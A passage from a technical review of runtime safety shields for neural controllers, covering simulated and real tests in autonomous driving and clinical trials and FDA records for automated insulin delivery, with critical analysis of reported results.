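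If the margin is 0.1, the product of the first three factors is 0.2 per second, and $L_f$ is 1 per second, the solution is 0.35 seconds. At ten cycles per second, that leaves two cycles for the reply. If $L_f$ is 5 per second, the solution falls to 0.19 seconds, which leaves no cycles for the reply, so the car has to compute the command itself. The bound is conservative, so it may rule out waiting when waiting would be harmless.

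Perception delay also changes the safe set. The car moves while a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle, so the shield subtracts a fixed distance from the estimate. At 20 m/s and ten cycles per second, the shield has to subtract about two metres if the car is heading straight for the obstacle. This corrects only for the delay, and the proof assumes the network estimates the state correctly.

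### A safety controller behind a neural planner

*Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes FusionAssurance, a later system from a different group than the one behind *KnowSafe*. It places the safety check after a network that handles both perception and planning. The network takes in three camera images and lidar data, and outputs a planned path, a map of nearby obstacles, and estimates of whether the car is at a junction, a red light or a stop sign.

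A model-predictive controller then chooses the acceleration and steering. It uses equations for the car's motion to find the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost, which rises with distance from the planned path, with large or abrupt commands, and with closeness to obstacles. The cost of an obstacle is

$$F=\frac{K_o}{\Delta x^2/a^2+\Delta y^2/b^2},$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances along and across the obstacle, $a$ and $b$ are half its length and width, and $K_o$ is a weight that is larger for pedestrians and cyclists. In one test, $K_o$ was 60 and the weight on following the path was 15. If that weight multiplies the squared distance from the path, being two half-lengths behind another car costs as much as being one metre off the path.

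The weights also change with the network's estimate of whether the car is at a junction. When the estimate goes from certainly on the road to certainly at a junction, the obstacle weight triples and the path weight falls to a third, so obstacles count nine times as much relative to the path. This lets the car leave the planned path to get around another vehicle.

Experts supplied the motion equations and the cost function's form and weights. The path and obstacle map came from a network trained on a million frames recorded while a rule-based program drove in CARLA. Obstacles only add to a cost that the controller weighs against other costs, so no hard constraint forbids a collision. Unlike a shield that passes safe commands unchanged, the controller computes every command, so there are no separate interventions to count.

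Hang Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 42 routes. In the table, a drive without violations has an infraction score of 1, and the driving score combines the infraction score with the share of the route completed. The simpler lidar method flattens the measurements into a two-dimensional count, while the more detailed method keeps more of their three-dimensional shape.

| Lidar processing | Controller | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
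|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Proportional-integral-derivative | 93.8% | 0.865 | 81.1 |
| Simple | Predictive, with obstacle costs | 97.2% | 0.857 | 83.2 |
| Detailed | Proportional-integral-derivative | 97.0% | 0.840 | 81.4 |
| Detailed | Predictive, no obstacle costs | 97.8% | 0.844 | 82.6 |
| Detailed | Predictive, with obstacle costs | 99.97% | 0.907 | 90.7 |

With detailed lidar processing, adding the obstacle costs raised the driving score by 8.1 points. The car also got further, partly because it no longer got stuck. At one T-junction, two cars each stopped to let the other pass, and neither moved again. With the obstacle costs, the car steered around the other vehicle and drove on. A shield that only brakes would leave both cars waiting. Comfort was part of the controller's cost, but the paper reports no measurement of it.

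A competing system, TransFuser++, had fewer violations than FusionAssurance, with an infraction score of 0.982. But it completed only 92.0 percent of the routes, so its driving score was 90.2, half a point lower. Hang Zhou and colleagues argued that the driving score, which combines both measures, is fairer because a car that stops early has less time to commit violations. That is reasonable, but FusionAssurance's lead comes from completing more of the routes, and its paper does not report how much scores varied over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether such a small lead is real.

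The training data came from all eight available CARLA towns and the test routes from six of them, so the network was tested only in towns it had been trained on. Driving networks have also changed since 2024. A planner that includes a large vision-language model may make different mistakes from those the controller corrected in these tests.

### A shield in a few lines of code

A very short program can also act as a shield. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) describes Aegis, which pairs a neural network with a simple backup controller. The backup's command is a weighted sum of the measured quantities, $K=\theta_1x_1+\dots+\theta_nx_n$. If the network's command $c$ differs from $K$ by more than a threshold $\lambda$, the shield sends $K$ instead.

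Aegis finds the weights and the threshold in four steps:

1. It nudges the simulated machine slightly from its starting state and records the responses, which gives a linear model of how the machine moves.
2. A standard method computes initial weights for the backup from this model.
3. A program calculates the starting states from which the backup would stay safe forever. If any permitted starting state is missing, it adjusts the weights and checks again.
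4. A search program runs the neural network with different thresholds and picks the best one.

Experts supply the safety limits, the permitted starting states and the costs used in the second step. Operating data supply the motion model, the threshold and the adjustments to the weights. Only the threshold depends on how the neural network behaves. Shi and colleagues avoided copying the network's behaviour into the backup because the network might be unsafe.

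The tests of Aegis covered eight control tasks, three of which involved driving. In two, a car at constant speed had to stay near the centre line, and in the third, one network controlled four cars driving in a line. The table gives totals for 1,000 runs of 5,000 cycles each. The older shield, VRL, uses a barrier function with many more terms.

| Task | Unsafe runs without a shield | Interventions, Aegis | Interventions, VRL |
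|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2 m of the centre line | 35 | 127 | 147 |
| Stay within 1.5 m of the centre line | 60 | 139 | 292 |
| Keep four cars at safe distances | 7 | 17 | 18 |

Both shields eliminated the unsafe runs. On the driving tasks, Aegis added 1.0 to 2.2 seconds of computing time. Even if that is the time added to a single run, it is less than half a millisecond per cycle, so such a shield can check commands fast enough for use in a car.

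Aegis slowed control. Averaged over all eight tasks, the network alone took 13.3 cycles to reach a steady state, the network with Aegis took 23.6, and the backup alone took 25.1, so the shield removed most of the network's speed advantage over the backup. The slowdown seems too large for an average of 313 interventions per 1,000 runs, because each intervention would have to delay the steady state by about 33 cycles on average. Shi and colleagues may have measured the delay only in runs where the shield intervened.

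The proof covers only the backup controller, not its combination with the network. While the machine runs, the shield compares two commands but never checks whether the backup can recover from the current state, so a well-chosen threshold is essential. With random thresholds, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 were unsafe even with the verified backup, compared with 79 without a shield. Switching between controllers at the wrong moments can apparently be less safe than using the network alone.

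The search for a threshold doesn't put safety strictly first, either. It minimises

$$\log(V+1)-\frac{V^*}{I+1},$$

where $V$ is the number of safety violations, $I$ the number of interventions and $V^*$ the number of those that were necessary. Suppose one threshold allows no violations but only 20 percent of its interventions are necessary. Its score is about −0.20. Another allows one violation, and 95 percent of its interventions are necessary. With a natural logarithm, its score is about −0.26, so the search prefers it. Discarding every threshold with a violation before comparing interventions would fix this.

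### The driver, emergency braking and a command check

A car with driver assistance has other defences against a bad command. The driver can take over, and automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is imminent. A simple calculation shows how much these defences depend on timing and on correct distances.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, and a fault makes the follower accelerate at 2 m/s². Without intervention, they collide after 5.5 seconds. The command check uses a rule like those in the OpenPilot tests and brakes if the gap is less than the distance the follower covers in two seconds and the closing speed is rising. Emergency braking starts when the cars would collide within 1.5 seconds at their current closing speed. The driver needs 1.92 seconds to respond after noticing the problem. Once it responds, each defence can brake at 5 m/s² immediately.

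The table shows when each defence brakes and how much of the gap between the cars is left once they stop getting closer. In the last two columns, the command check and emergency braking use the same faulty information about the road as the controller.

| Defence | Distance correct | Distance reads 30 m too long | Car ahead not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command check | Within one cycle, about 30 m left | After 2.9 s, 18 m left | Collision |
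| Emergency braking | After 4.2 s, 5.5 m left | Collision | Collision |
| Driver who notices after 1 s | After 2.9 s, 18 m left | Same | Same |
| Driver who notices after 3 s | After 4.9 s, collision at 6.2 m/s | Same | Same |

The command check does best when the measured distance is accurate because it acts before the closing speed has built up. Its wide margin also allows for a large error in distance, whereas emergency braking fails in that case because it waits until the last moment. If the software misses the other car, no margin helps because the check has no gap to measure, and only an attentive driver or a separate sensor can prevent the collision.

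A wide margin also has a drawback. Many people follow the car ahead at 1.5 seconds in ordinary traffic, and this rule would brake whenever they began to get closer, which could surprise the driver behind.

### Shared and independent sensing

The main objection to shields for driving is that a shield using the controller's perception shares the errors in that perception. The tests of *ShieldNN* and Aegis can't address this objection, because the simulator gave both shields the true positions. The tests show that a shield can correct a bad decision made from accurate information.

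FusionAssurance offers some evidence that a safety controller helps more when perception is better, because its controller relies on the network's own obstacle map. Replacing the basic controller with the full safety controller raised the driving score by 9.2 points with detailed lidar processing but by only 2.1 points with simple processing. With simple processing, the infraction score even fell slightly. Hang Zhou and colleagues listed the detection of static obstacles as future work, since the controller cannot steer around an object that is missing from the network's map.

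A shield that shares the network's perception can still correct a bad plan when that perception is right. In another of their examples, the network had detected another car 3.5 metres ahead, but its first planned point was 4 metres away and the other car wasn't on the planned path. An older safety check looked only for obstacles on that path and would have let the car drive on. The new controller considered every obstacle on the map and avoided the collision.

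Giving the shield its own sensor should help with the other kind. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested such a design on a real rover in a corridor. A learned controller steered the rover, while a separate monitor used lidar to limit its speed near obstacles and stop it if one came too close. The monitor did not use the camera because distances estimated from images are less accurate. Experts chose the distances and speed limits, then adjusted them in braking tests because the wheels slipped on the floor.

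The monitor ran on the same computer as the neural network but in an isolated part of it, so a software failure in the network couldn't stop the monitor. Over 99 percent of messages made the round trip between the two parts in 10 microseconds or less. The lidar was the slowest component, producing a new scan every 100 milliseconds. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed near the walls and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

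At its top speed of 3 m/s, the rover covers 30 centimetres between scans. A car at 20 m/s covers two metres and, with the same braking, needs 44 times the rover's distance to stop, so its lidar would have to detect obstacles reliably from much further away. Nesti and colleagues kept the side limits small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

The neural network and the monitor in this test used the same lidar distances, so a wrong lidar reading would have given both false information. The camera only detected a marker at the end of the corridor. No wrong lidar readings occurred in the experiments, and Nesti and colleagues recommended adding a separate check for sensor faults.

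Even two different sensors can fail together. Suppose that each misses one obstacle in 100. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses, the rate is

$$0.01^2+0.1\times0.01\times0.99\approx0.0011,$$

or about one in 900. Heavy fog could cause such a correlation because it affects both cameras and lidar. A second sensor still helps a great deal in this example, but multiplying the two miss rates makes the car look 11 times safer than it is.

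A second sensor also adds its own false detections. If the shield brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, it has fewer false alarms but misses every obstacle that either sensor misses. A shield could instead slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard when both do. This works only if the car detects the obstacle early enough for slowing down to help.

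The same concern applies to *VLM-CASE*, which adjusts its safety limits using labels from a front-camera image. A car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in the two seconds between updates. If glare or dirt on the lens affects both the labels and the controller's view of the road, the limits may be too loose just when the controller is most likely to make a mistake. A measurement of grip from wheel slip, for instance, would not depend on the camera.

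## Patient recordings and clinical trials

Researchers cannot inject faults into a real patient's pump, so evidence from people has to come from recordings and clinical trials. Researchers can use recordings to check how well a shield's model forecasts real glucose. Clinical trials can test an intervention, and the simplest one, stopping the pump, has had good results in several randomised trials. Trials of neural-network controllers are few and very small.

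### Forecasts tested on recorded glucose

Zhou and colleagues tested *KnowSafe*'s glucose predictor on two public datasets. PSO3 comes from a six-week clinical trial with 45 people at three centres in the United States and Canada. The OpenAPS Data Commons contains recordings donated by users of open-source insulin systems, covering more than 46,000 days and 10 million sensor readings.

The network's typical prediction error was 6.35 mg/dL on PSO3 and 7.69 mg/dL on the Data Commons. An earlier model built from physiological equations had an error of 7.19 mg/dL on the same PSO3 patients, so the network's error was about 12 percent lower.

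An error of 6.35 mg/dL is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how far ahead the network was forecasting in these tests. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL per minute, a program that repeats the latest reading is off by 5 mg/dL after five minutes and by 30 after half an hour. An error of 6.35 would therefore be ordinary for a five-minute forecast but remarkably low for a two-hour one. The networks that Prendin and colleagues trained had errors above 21 mg/dL at 30 minutes, which suggests that the horizon here was short.

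The figure is also an average over all readings, including many hours when glucose hardly changes. A shield needs accurate forecasts during fast falls, but a network can predict these poorly and still have a low average error.

### Doses that nobody gave

A recording can't test a shield's corrections, because it shows only what followed the dose the patient received. Suppose a patient's glucose was 140 mg/dL, the pump gave one unit of insulin, and glucose fell to 85. If the shield would have withheld that unit, the recording doesn't show what the patient's glucose would have been without it. A model could estimate it, but the estimate would depend on the model's assumptions about how insulin works, which the test is supposed to check.

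Zhou and colleagues also left out hazard alarms because, they said, these datasets rarely include hazards and adverse events. That is plausible for seizures and other serious harm, but doubtful for hazards, which they define as glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. PSO3 matches the trial that Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues described in *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia* (2014) in number of participants, length and centres, and is very probably the same one. That trial included 970 nights without any automatic intervention. Glucose reached 70 or lower on 45 percent of them and rose above 180 on 57 percent, which provides plenty of data for testing alarms. Zhou and colleagues had already tested their 2021 monitor's alarms on recordings from a clinical trial.

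In such a test, a correct warning could look like a false alarm if the person ate just after the shield predicted low glucose. People ate carbohydrate during 15 percent of those nights. The recordings also contain few of the controller faults that *KnowSafe* is designed to catch.

### Stopping the pump at a low reading

A randomised trial can show the effect of a different dose because researchers assign patients to doses at random. The simplest shield tested this way stops the pump when the sensor reading falls to a set threshold.

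Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested automatic interruption of insulin on 247 people with type 1 diabetes aged 16 to 70. All of them had a pump and a glucose sensor, and had shown at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week trial run. For the next three months, 121 used a pump that stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor read 70 mg/dL or less, and the other 126 used a pump without this feature.

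| Outcome at night | Without suspension | With suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose episodes per person per week | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of sensor readings below 70 mg/dL | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of sensor readings below 50 mg/dL | 2.8% | 1.2% |

The feature reduced the deepest lows the most. But insulin delivered before each suspension kept working, and after 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours, a third of the readings were still below 70.

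The drawback was higher glucose later in the night. Two hours after the pump restarted, average glucose was 169 mg/dL and 26 percent of readings were above 200. The researchers didn't know whether patients had eaten, so food may have caused some of the rise. Over the whole three months, any increase in average glucose was too small to detect. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several weeks, changed by nearly the same amount in both groups.

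Patients knew which pump they had, and the sensor that triggered the suspensions also measured the results. Medtronic, which makes the pump, sponsored the study, and its employees took part in the analysis. But the difference between the groups was large, and they used similar amounts of insulin, so the suspensions are the most likely explanation.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers defined as an episode that caused a coma or seizure or required medical help. Four people had one, all in the group without suspension. If suspension made no difference, all four would fall into the same group by chance about one time in eight.

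The details of the four events weaken the case further. Patients had instructions to keep the feature on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., but two of the events began at 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., when its use was optional. In a third, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a pump set to stop at 70 would have kept running. Only the event at 12:30 a.m., with a lowest reading of 40, clearly fits the situation the feature was designed for.

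### Stopping the pump on a forecast

Maahs and colleagues tested a preemptive version, which stopped the pump if it predicted that glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL in the next 30 minutes. A bedside laptop ran a Kalman filter, which estimates the current glucose level and its rate of change from noisy measurements. For example, if glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 0.8 mg/dL per minute, a straight-line forecast gives 76 mg/dL after 30 minutes, so the pump stops.

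Fixed rules limited what the forecast could do:

- The pump always stopped at 70 mg/dL, whatever the forecast.
- It never stopped above 230 mg/dL, or when the readings suggested that the patient was lying on the sensor, which can make it read too low.
- It restarted at the first rise in glucose.
- It could stop for at most 120 minutes in any 150, and for at most three hours a night.

This small shield combines measured data with expert constraints. Its time limits also protect the patient if the sensor wrongly reads low, because the shield can then stop the insulin for only three hours.

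The 45 participants were 15 to 45 years old and used the equipment at home for about 42 nights each. The laptop randomly switched the algorithm on or off each night, and the participants didn't know when it was active. Each person used the same pump and sensor on both kinds of night, so the comparison isolates the shield's effect.

| Outcome | Algorithm off (970 nights) | Algorithm on (942 nights) |
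|---|---|---|
| At least one reading of 60 mg/dL or less | 33% | 21% |
| Readings of 60 or less for over two hours | 11% | 3% |
| Morning blood glucose of 70 or less | 9% | 2% |
| Morning blood glucose above 180 | 21% | 27% |
| Morning blood glucose above 250 | 6% | 6% |
| Participant ate carbohydrate overnight | 15% | 8% |

The morning results came from a separate blood glucose meter, which confirms that the improvement was not just an artefact of the sensor. The shield also caused mildly high readings more often in the morning, which seems a reasonable trade-off for far fewer long episodes of low glucose. Ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, were high on less than 1 percent of mornings with or without the algorithm. No serious adverse events occurred.

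The algorithm helped little at the start of the night. In the first three hours, the chance of a reading of 60 or less was 14 percent with the algorithm and 18 percent without it. On nights without such a reading in those hours, the chance of one later that night was 8 percent with the algorithm and 18 percent without it. Maahs and colleagues attributed the small early benefit to insulin given before the system was switched on.

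The pump stopped at least once on 76 percent of the active nights, although glucose reached 70 or less on only 45 percent of the control nights. Because nights were assigned at random, the pump must have stopped on roughly 30 percent of nights when glucose would have stayed above 70 even without a stop. These unnecessary stops did little harm, since the patient missed only some background insulin. In the simulated tests of the 2021 monitors, by contrast, a false alarm about too little insulin triggered a maximum dose. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on how the shield responds to them.

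The random assignment also partly solves the problem of doses that nobody gave. A researcher could run the algorithm over the control nights, mark each moment when it would have stopped the pump, and compare what happened next with what happened after real stops on active nights. A predictor with a correct model of insulin should forecast the difference. This would test *KnowSafe*'s predictor harder than the overall error that Zhou and colleagues reported, though it would cover only withheld background insulin, not extra doses.

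Other trials support the basic finding. *Predictive Low-Glucose Insulin Suspension Reduces Duration of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Children* (Buckingham, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2015) used the same night-by-night design with children aged 4 to 14. In one of the two age groups, median time below 70 mg/dL fell from 10.1 to 4.6 percent of the night. A review, *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2023), identified 11 studies of threshold or predictive suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the studies and supplied equipment or other support for three more.

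### Neural networks that copy another controller

In the suspension trials, the shield guarded a pump that followed a preset background rate. Testing a shield around a learned controller requires a learned controller that doctors are willing to use on people. The first such controllers have been networks that copy a conventional algorithm.

Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) built a neural-network version of their own model-predictive controller. According to the protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), three earlier randomised trials had tested the original. The network therefore imitated a well-studied controller, and the new trial tested whether the network version was safe and practical.

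Fifteen adults took part. MedPath's *Adaptive Motif-Based Control*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes them as users of a commercial automated system who switched to a research pump during supervised hotel stays. Beforehand, the researchers downloaded a week of each person's pump data to establish a baseline and set up the controller. According to Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, one group used the network for 18 hours and then switched to the original controller. The other group used them in the opposite order.

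Time in range was almost identical with the two controllers, and the network needed much less computing power, according to UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. The lower computing demand matters for pumps with small processors. But 15 people used the network for 18 hours each, a total of only 270 hours, with staff on hand throughout.

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025) reports a pilot trial of AIDANET, the tiny network introduced earlier, in six adults going about their normal lives. They spent seven days with AIDANET and seven with their usual commercial system, while the researchers monitored safety remotely. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version.

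With AIDANET, average glucose was 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 during usual care, and participants spent 1.6 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL. When they didn't tell the system about meals, time in range was 67.7 percent. A simplified meal dose without carbohydrate counting raised it to 70.5 percent. As *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* points out, Pryor and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and six people are far too few to show that one system is better than another.

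The trial provides some evidence about the 1 percent of doses that differed most from the original algorithm's in the retrospective comparison. If the same share applied during the trial and the pump dosed at every cycle, the participants received about 120 such doses over their 42 days, without an obvious increase in low glucose.

The network's exact match with the original controller below 70 mg/dL is also only an observation about past data, and no fixed limit enforces it. A network trained to copy a cautious controller will usually be cautious too, but only separate code can guarantee that it never exceeds a given dose.

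Neither network learned to dose by trial and error, so these trials don't test the controllers that Kwon and colleagues studied on simulated patients. Those controllers performed worse when the patient changed. Reinforcement learning can produce a dosing strategy that nobody designed, while a network trained to copy an existing controller mostly inherits that controller's strengths and weaknesses.

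### Separating the shield from the controller

The UVA trial compared a neural network with the controller it copied, and the AIDANET trial compared a complete system with usual care. Neither trial compared the same network with and without a shield. If glucose stays in range in such a trial, the controller, the shield, the patient and the supervising staff may all have contributed.

Human approval can hide a learned system's errors in the same way. The systematic review, which covered searches up to July 2026, included seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management. In one, machine-learning software recommended doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and doctors decided whether to accept them. Patients spent 76.4 percent of the time with their glucose in the target range, compared with 73.6 percent when senior specialists chose the doses. The doctors accepted 98.9 percent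 of the recommendations, but the 1.1 percent they didn't accept may have included a few dangerous doses. The trial can't show what would have happened if patients had received every recommended dose.

Maahs and colleagues' design could also be used to test the shield on a neural-network controller. The network would run every night, with its shield switched on or off at random. Because switching off the shield could be dangerous, a first study might run the shield silently and record which doses it would have blocked. That would measure how often the shield would intervene, but not whether its interventions help.

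A full comparison would need many nights. Maahs and colleagues planned for 1,890 to detect a fall from 30 to 15 percent in the share of nights with low glucose. They increased the number sixfold because of sensor errors alone. Detecting an effect on a rarer hazard would take even more nights.

### Rare events and the rule of three

Small trials are weakest on the outcome that matters most, severe hypoglycaemia. Suppose that each person has a probability $p$ of a severe event during a trial and that $n$ people take part. The chance that nobody has one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

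$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

By the rule of three, if none of 45 people has a severe event, the true rate over the length of the trial could still be as high as $3/45$, or about 7 percent. The exact formula gives 6.4 percent. The approximation is worse for very small groups: with six people, it gives 50 percent, while the exact figure is 39 percent.

The same reasoning applies to the length of the trial. If nobody has an event in $T$ years of combined use, the rate could still be as high as about $3/T$ per year. The next table shows which rates trials of these sizes would rule out if no severe events occurred. For the overnight system, 365 nights count as a year.

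| System | People using it | Combined use | Highest compatible share of people affected | Highest compatible events per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold suspension | 121 | About 30 years | 2% | 0.1 |
| Predictive suspension | 45 | 942 nights | 6% | 1.2 |
| Neural network in the hotel | 15 | 270 hours | 18% | 97 |
| AIDANET | 6 | 42 days | 39% | 26 |

People without automatic suspension in the trial by Bergenstal and colleagues had 0.13 severe events per person per year. The absence of severe events in six people using AIDANET would therefore be compatible with a rate 200 times as high. Nobody believes the real rate is close to that, because of the controller that AIDANET copies and the glucose levels measured with AIDANET.

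Even these limits apply only to the conditions of the trial. Staff in a hotel can give someone sugar before low glucose becomes severe, so a lack of severe episodes there partly reflects the staff's help. The home trials also left out some of the riskiest situations. Bergenstal and colleagues excluded people with more than one severe episode in the previous six months. Maahs and colleagues told participants not to use the system when they were ill and required a bedtime glucose between 90 and 270 mg/dL.

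Trials therefore use time below 70 or 54 mg/dL, which researchers can measure in every participant. Less time at low glucose should mean fewer severe events, but the link is imperfect, since one patient had a severe event even though their sensor never read below 76 mg/dL.

Measuring severe events directly would take a much larger trial. If a shield halved their rate from 0.13 to 0.065 per person per year, a trial would need about 360 people in each group for a full year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The largest suspension trial in the 2023 review had 247 participants in total.

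## Records of devices and vehicles in use

Records of everyday use contain many of the rare failures that trials miss, but they are harder to interpret because nobody assigned the devices at random and many failures go unrecorded.

### What 2.73 million reports count

*KnowSafe*, by Zhou and colleagues, cites 92 recalls and 2.73 million adverse-event reports to show why insulin systems need better protection. The figures come from the group's earlier paper, *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022), which used records from 2012 to 2021 in two databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One database lists recalls, and the other, MAUDE, collects reports from patients, clinicians and manufacturers about malfunctions, injuries and deaths.

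| Count, 2012–2021 | Glucose monitors | Insulin pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 48 | 44 |
| Products recalled | 5.25 million | 2.45 million |
| Adverse-event reports | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |

*KnowSafe* presents the totals as a record of the artificial pancreas, but they count reports about its components. The first commercial system that adjusted background insulin automatically went on sale in 2017, halfway through the period, so many of the reports probably concern sensors and pumps that people operated themselves, with no automatic controller for a shield to check.

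Report totals in MAUDE don't give a failure rate. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many people use each device and for how long, which MAUDE doesn't collect. It also requires knowing what share of failures people report, which can differ greatly between products. If one pump fails 1,000 times and its users report half the failures, it generates 500 reports. If another fails 2,000 times and its users report a tenth, it generates 200, so the pump with more failures looks safer. Recall counts have a similar problem, since one software defect can lead to the recall of every device that runs the software.

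Causes are just as hard to establish. Zhou and colleagues warned that root causes cannot be determined from the number of reports and the limited information in the public databases. A report of dangerously low glucose could result from a false sensor reading, a controller fault, or a patient entering a dose twice or going for an unusually long run. High and low readings are also common when the device is working properly. In the six-month trial that the group used to validate its simulators, patients' glucose was in the safe range only 66 percent of the time.

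Individual recalls are more useful than recall totals because they show that a particular kind of failure can happen. Zhou and colleagues matched each kind of fault they simulated for *KnowSafe*, such as stopped insulin delivery or altered controller inputs, to recalls of real devices. This supports their choice of faults but not how often they injected each kind, which affects the shield's average success rate. A shield that prevents 98 percent of hazards from one kind of fault and 70 percent from another prevents 84 percent overall if the two kinds are equally common, but 73 percent if nine in ten faults are of the second kind.

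### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott told customers that certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings below the patient's true glucose. The FDA later classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026.

An early alert from the FDA listed 736 serious injuries and the same seven deaths as of 14 November. The 124 additional injuries reported over the next eight weeks may have been new, but publicity about the recall may also have prompted people to report older ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reported that about three million affected sensors were distributed in the United States, and all seven deaths occurred elsewhere. Abbott told HealthDay that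 about 60 of the injuries occurred in the United States (*Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*).

Dividing 60 injuries by three million sensors gives one injury per 50,000 sensors. The risk from wearing a faulty sensor may be higher, because some of the three million may have worked correctly and some injuries may have gone unreported.

User reports helped reveal the fault. Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* attributes the discovery to product monitoring, in which users described false low readings, while Abbott's announcement on the FDA's site attributes it to internal testing. Both accounts can be true if the reports led to the tests.

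According to the FDA, false low readings are dangerous because people who trust them may eat too much carbohydrate, or delay or skip insulin. But the sensors can also send readings to a connected insulin pump, and a shield that relied on those readings could reinforce the error.

If a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, a patient whose true glucose is 125 appears to be at 65. The expert rules described earlier require the pump to stop below a fixed low limit. If that limit were 70, the shield would block insulin even if the controller had correctly decided to give some. As glucose rises, so does the reading, and the controller eventually resumes dosing. It then holds the reading near 120, which keeps the patient's true glucose near 180.

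A sensor stuck at 65 would be more dangerous because the pump would never restart unless the shield had a time limit like the one in the overnight system Maahs and colleagues tested.

*KnowSafe*'s later check against forecasts could miss a sensor that has read too low by a constant amount since the patient put it on, because the forecasts would start from the same false readings. A blood glucose meter avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the sensor. The FDA advises patients to use a meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, and a shield could request the same test before a long suspension of insulin.

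### Insulin that never reaches the patient

The pump's delivery record can also be wrong even when the sensor is accurate. Researchers have documented failures in clinical trials of the infusion set, the tubing and needle that carry insulin from the pump into the body. According to Zhou and colleagues, glucose typically keeps rising during these failures while the pump delivers more insulin.

A shield that estimates insulin on board from the pump's record fails in this situation. The patient in the earlier example is at 170 mg/dL with two units apparently still active. If both units leaked out through a loose needle, the shield would forecast a fall to 90 while glucose was in fact rising, and it would block most of any further dose. The expert rules against too little insulin mostly wouldn't correct this, because they apply only when insulin on board appears low.

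Once glucose passes 180 mg/dL, *KnowSafe* would at least detect a hazard, but extra insulin through the same needle wouldn't help. The patient has to replace the infusion set. A better shield would detect that several doses had failed to lower glucose and alert the patient to check the needle. It would also have to discard its estimate of active insulin after the replacement, or it could block a correction the patient needs.

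### How much automatic emergency braking helps

Millions of cars already use a shield, automatic emergency braking, although the controller it shields is usually a human driver. The research organisation MITRE conducted the largest recent comparison of cars with and without it for the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of car manufacturers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

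*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) uses equipment records from nine manufacturers for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. It matches these by vehicle identification number to police crash reports from 16 states. The matched data cover 7.7 million vehicles in crashes but do not include how far each vehicle had travelled.

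To make up for the missing distances, PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that emergency braking affects how often a car hits the one ahead but not how often another driver hits it from behind. The second kind of crash then serves as a measure of how much a group of cars is on the road. In its simplest form, the estimated reduction is

$$1-\frac{S_1/C_1}{S_0/C_0},$$

where $S$ counts cars that struck the one ahead and $C$ counts cars that another driver struck from behind. The subscript 1 means with emergency braking and 0 means without. If cars without the system strike 80 others for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it strike 40, the reduction is 50 percent. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as driver age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and model year.

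| Crash type | Severity | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car ahead | All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Hitting the car ahead | Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Hitting the car ahead | Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

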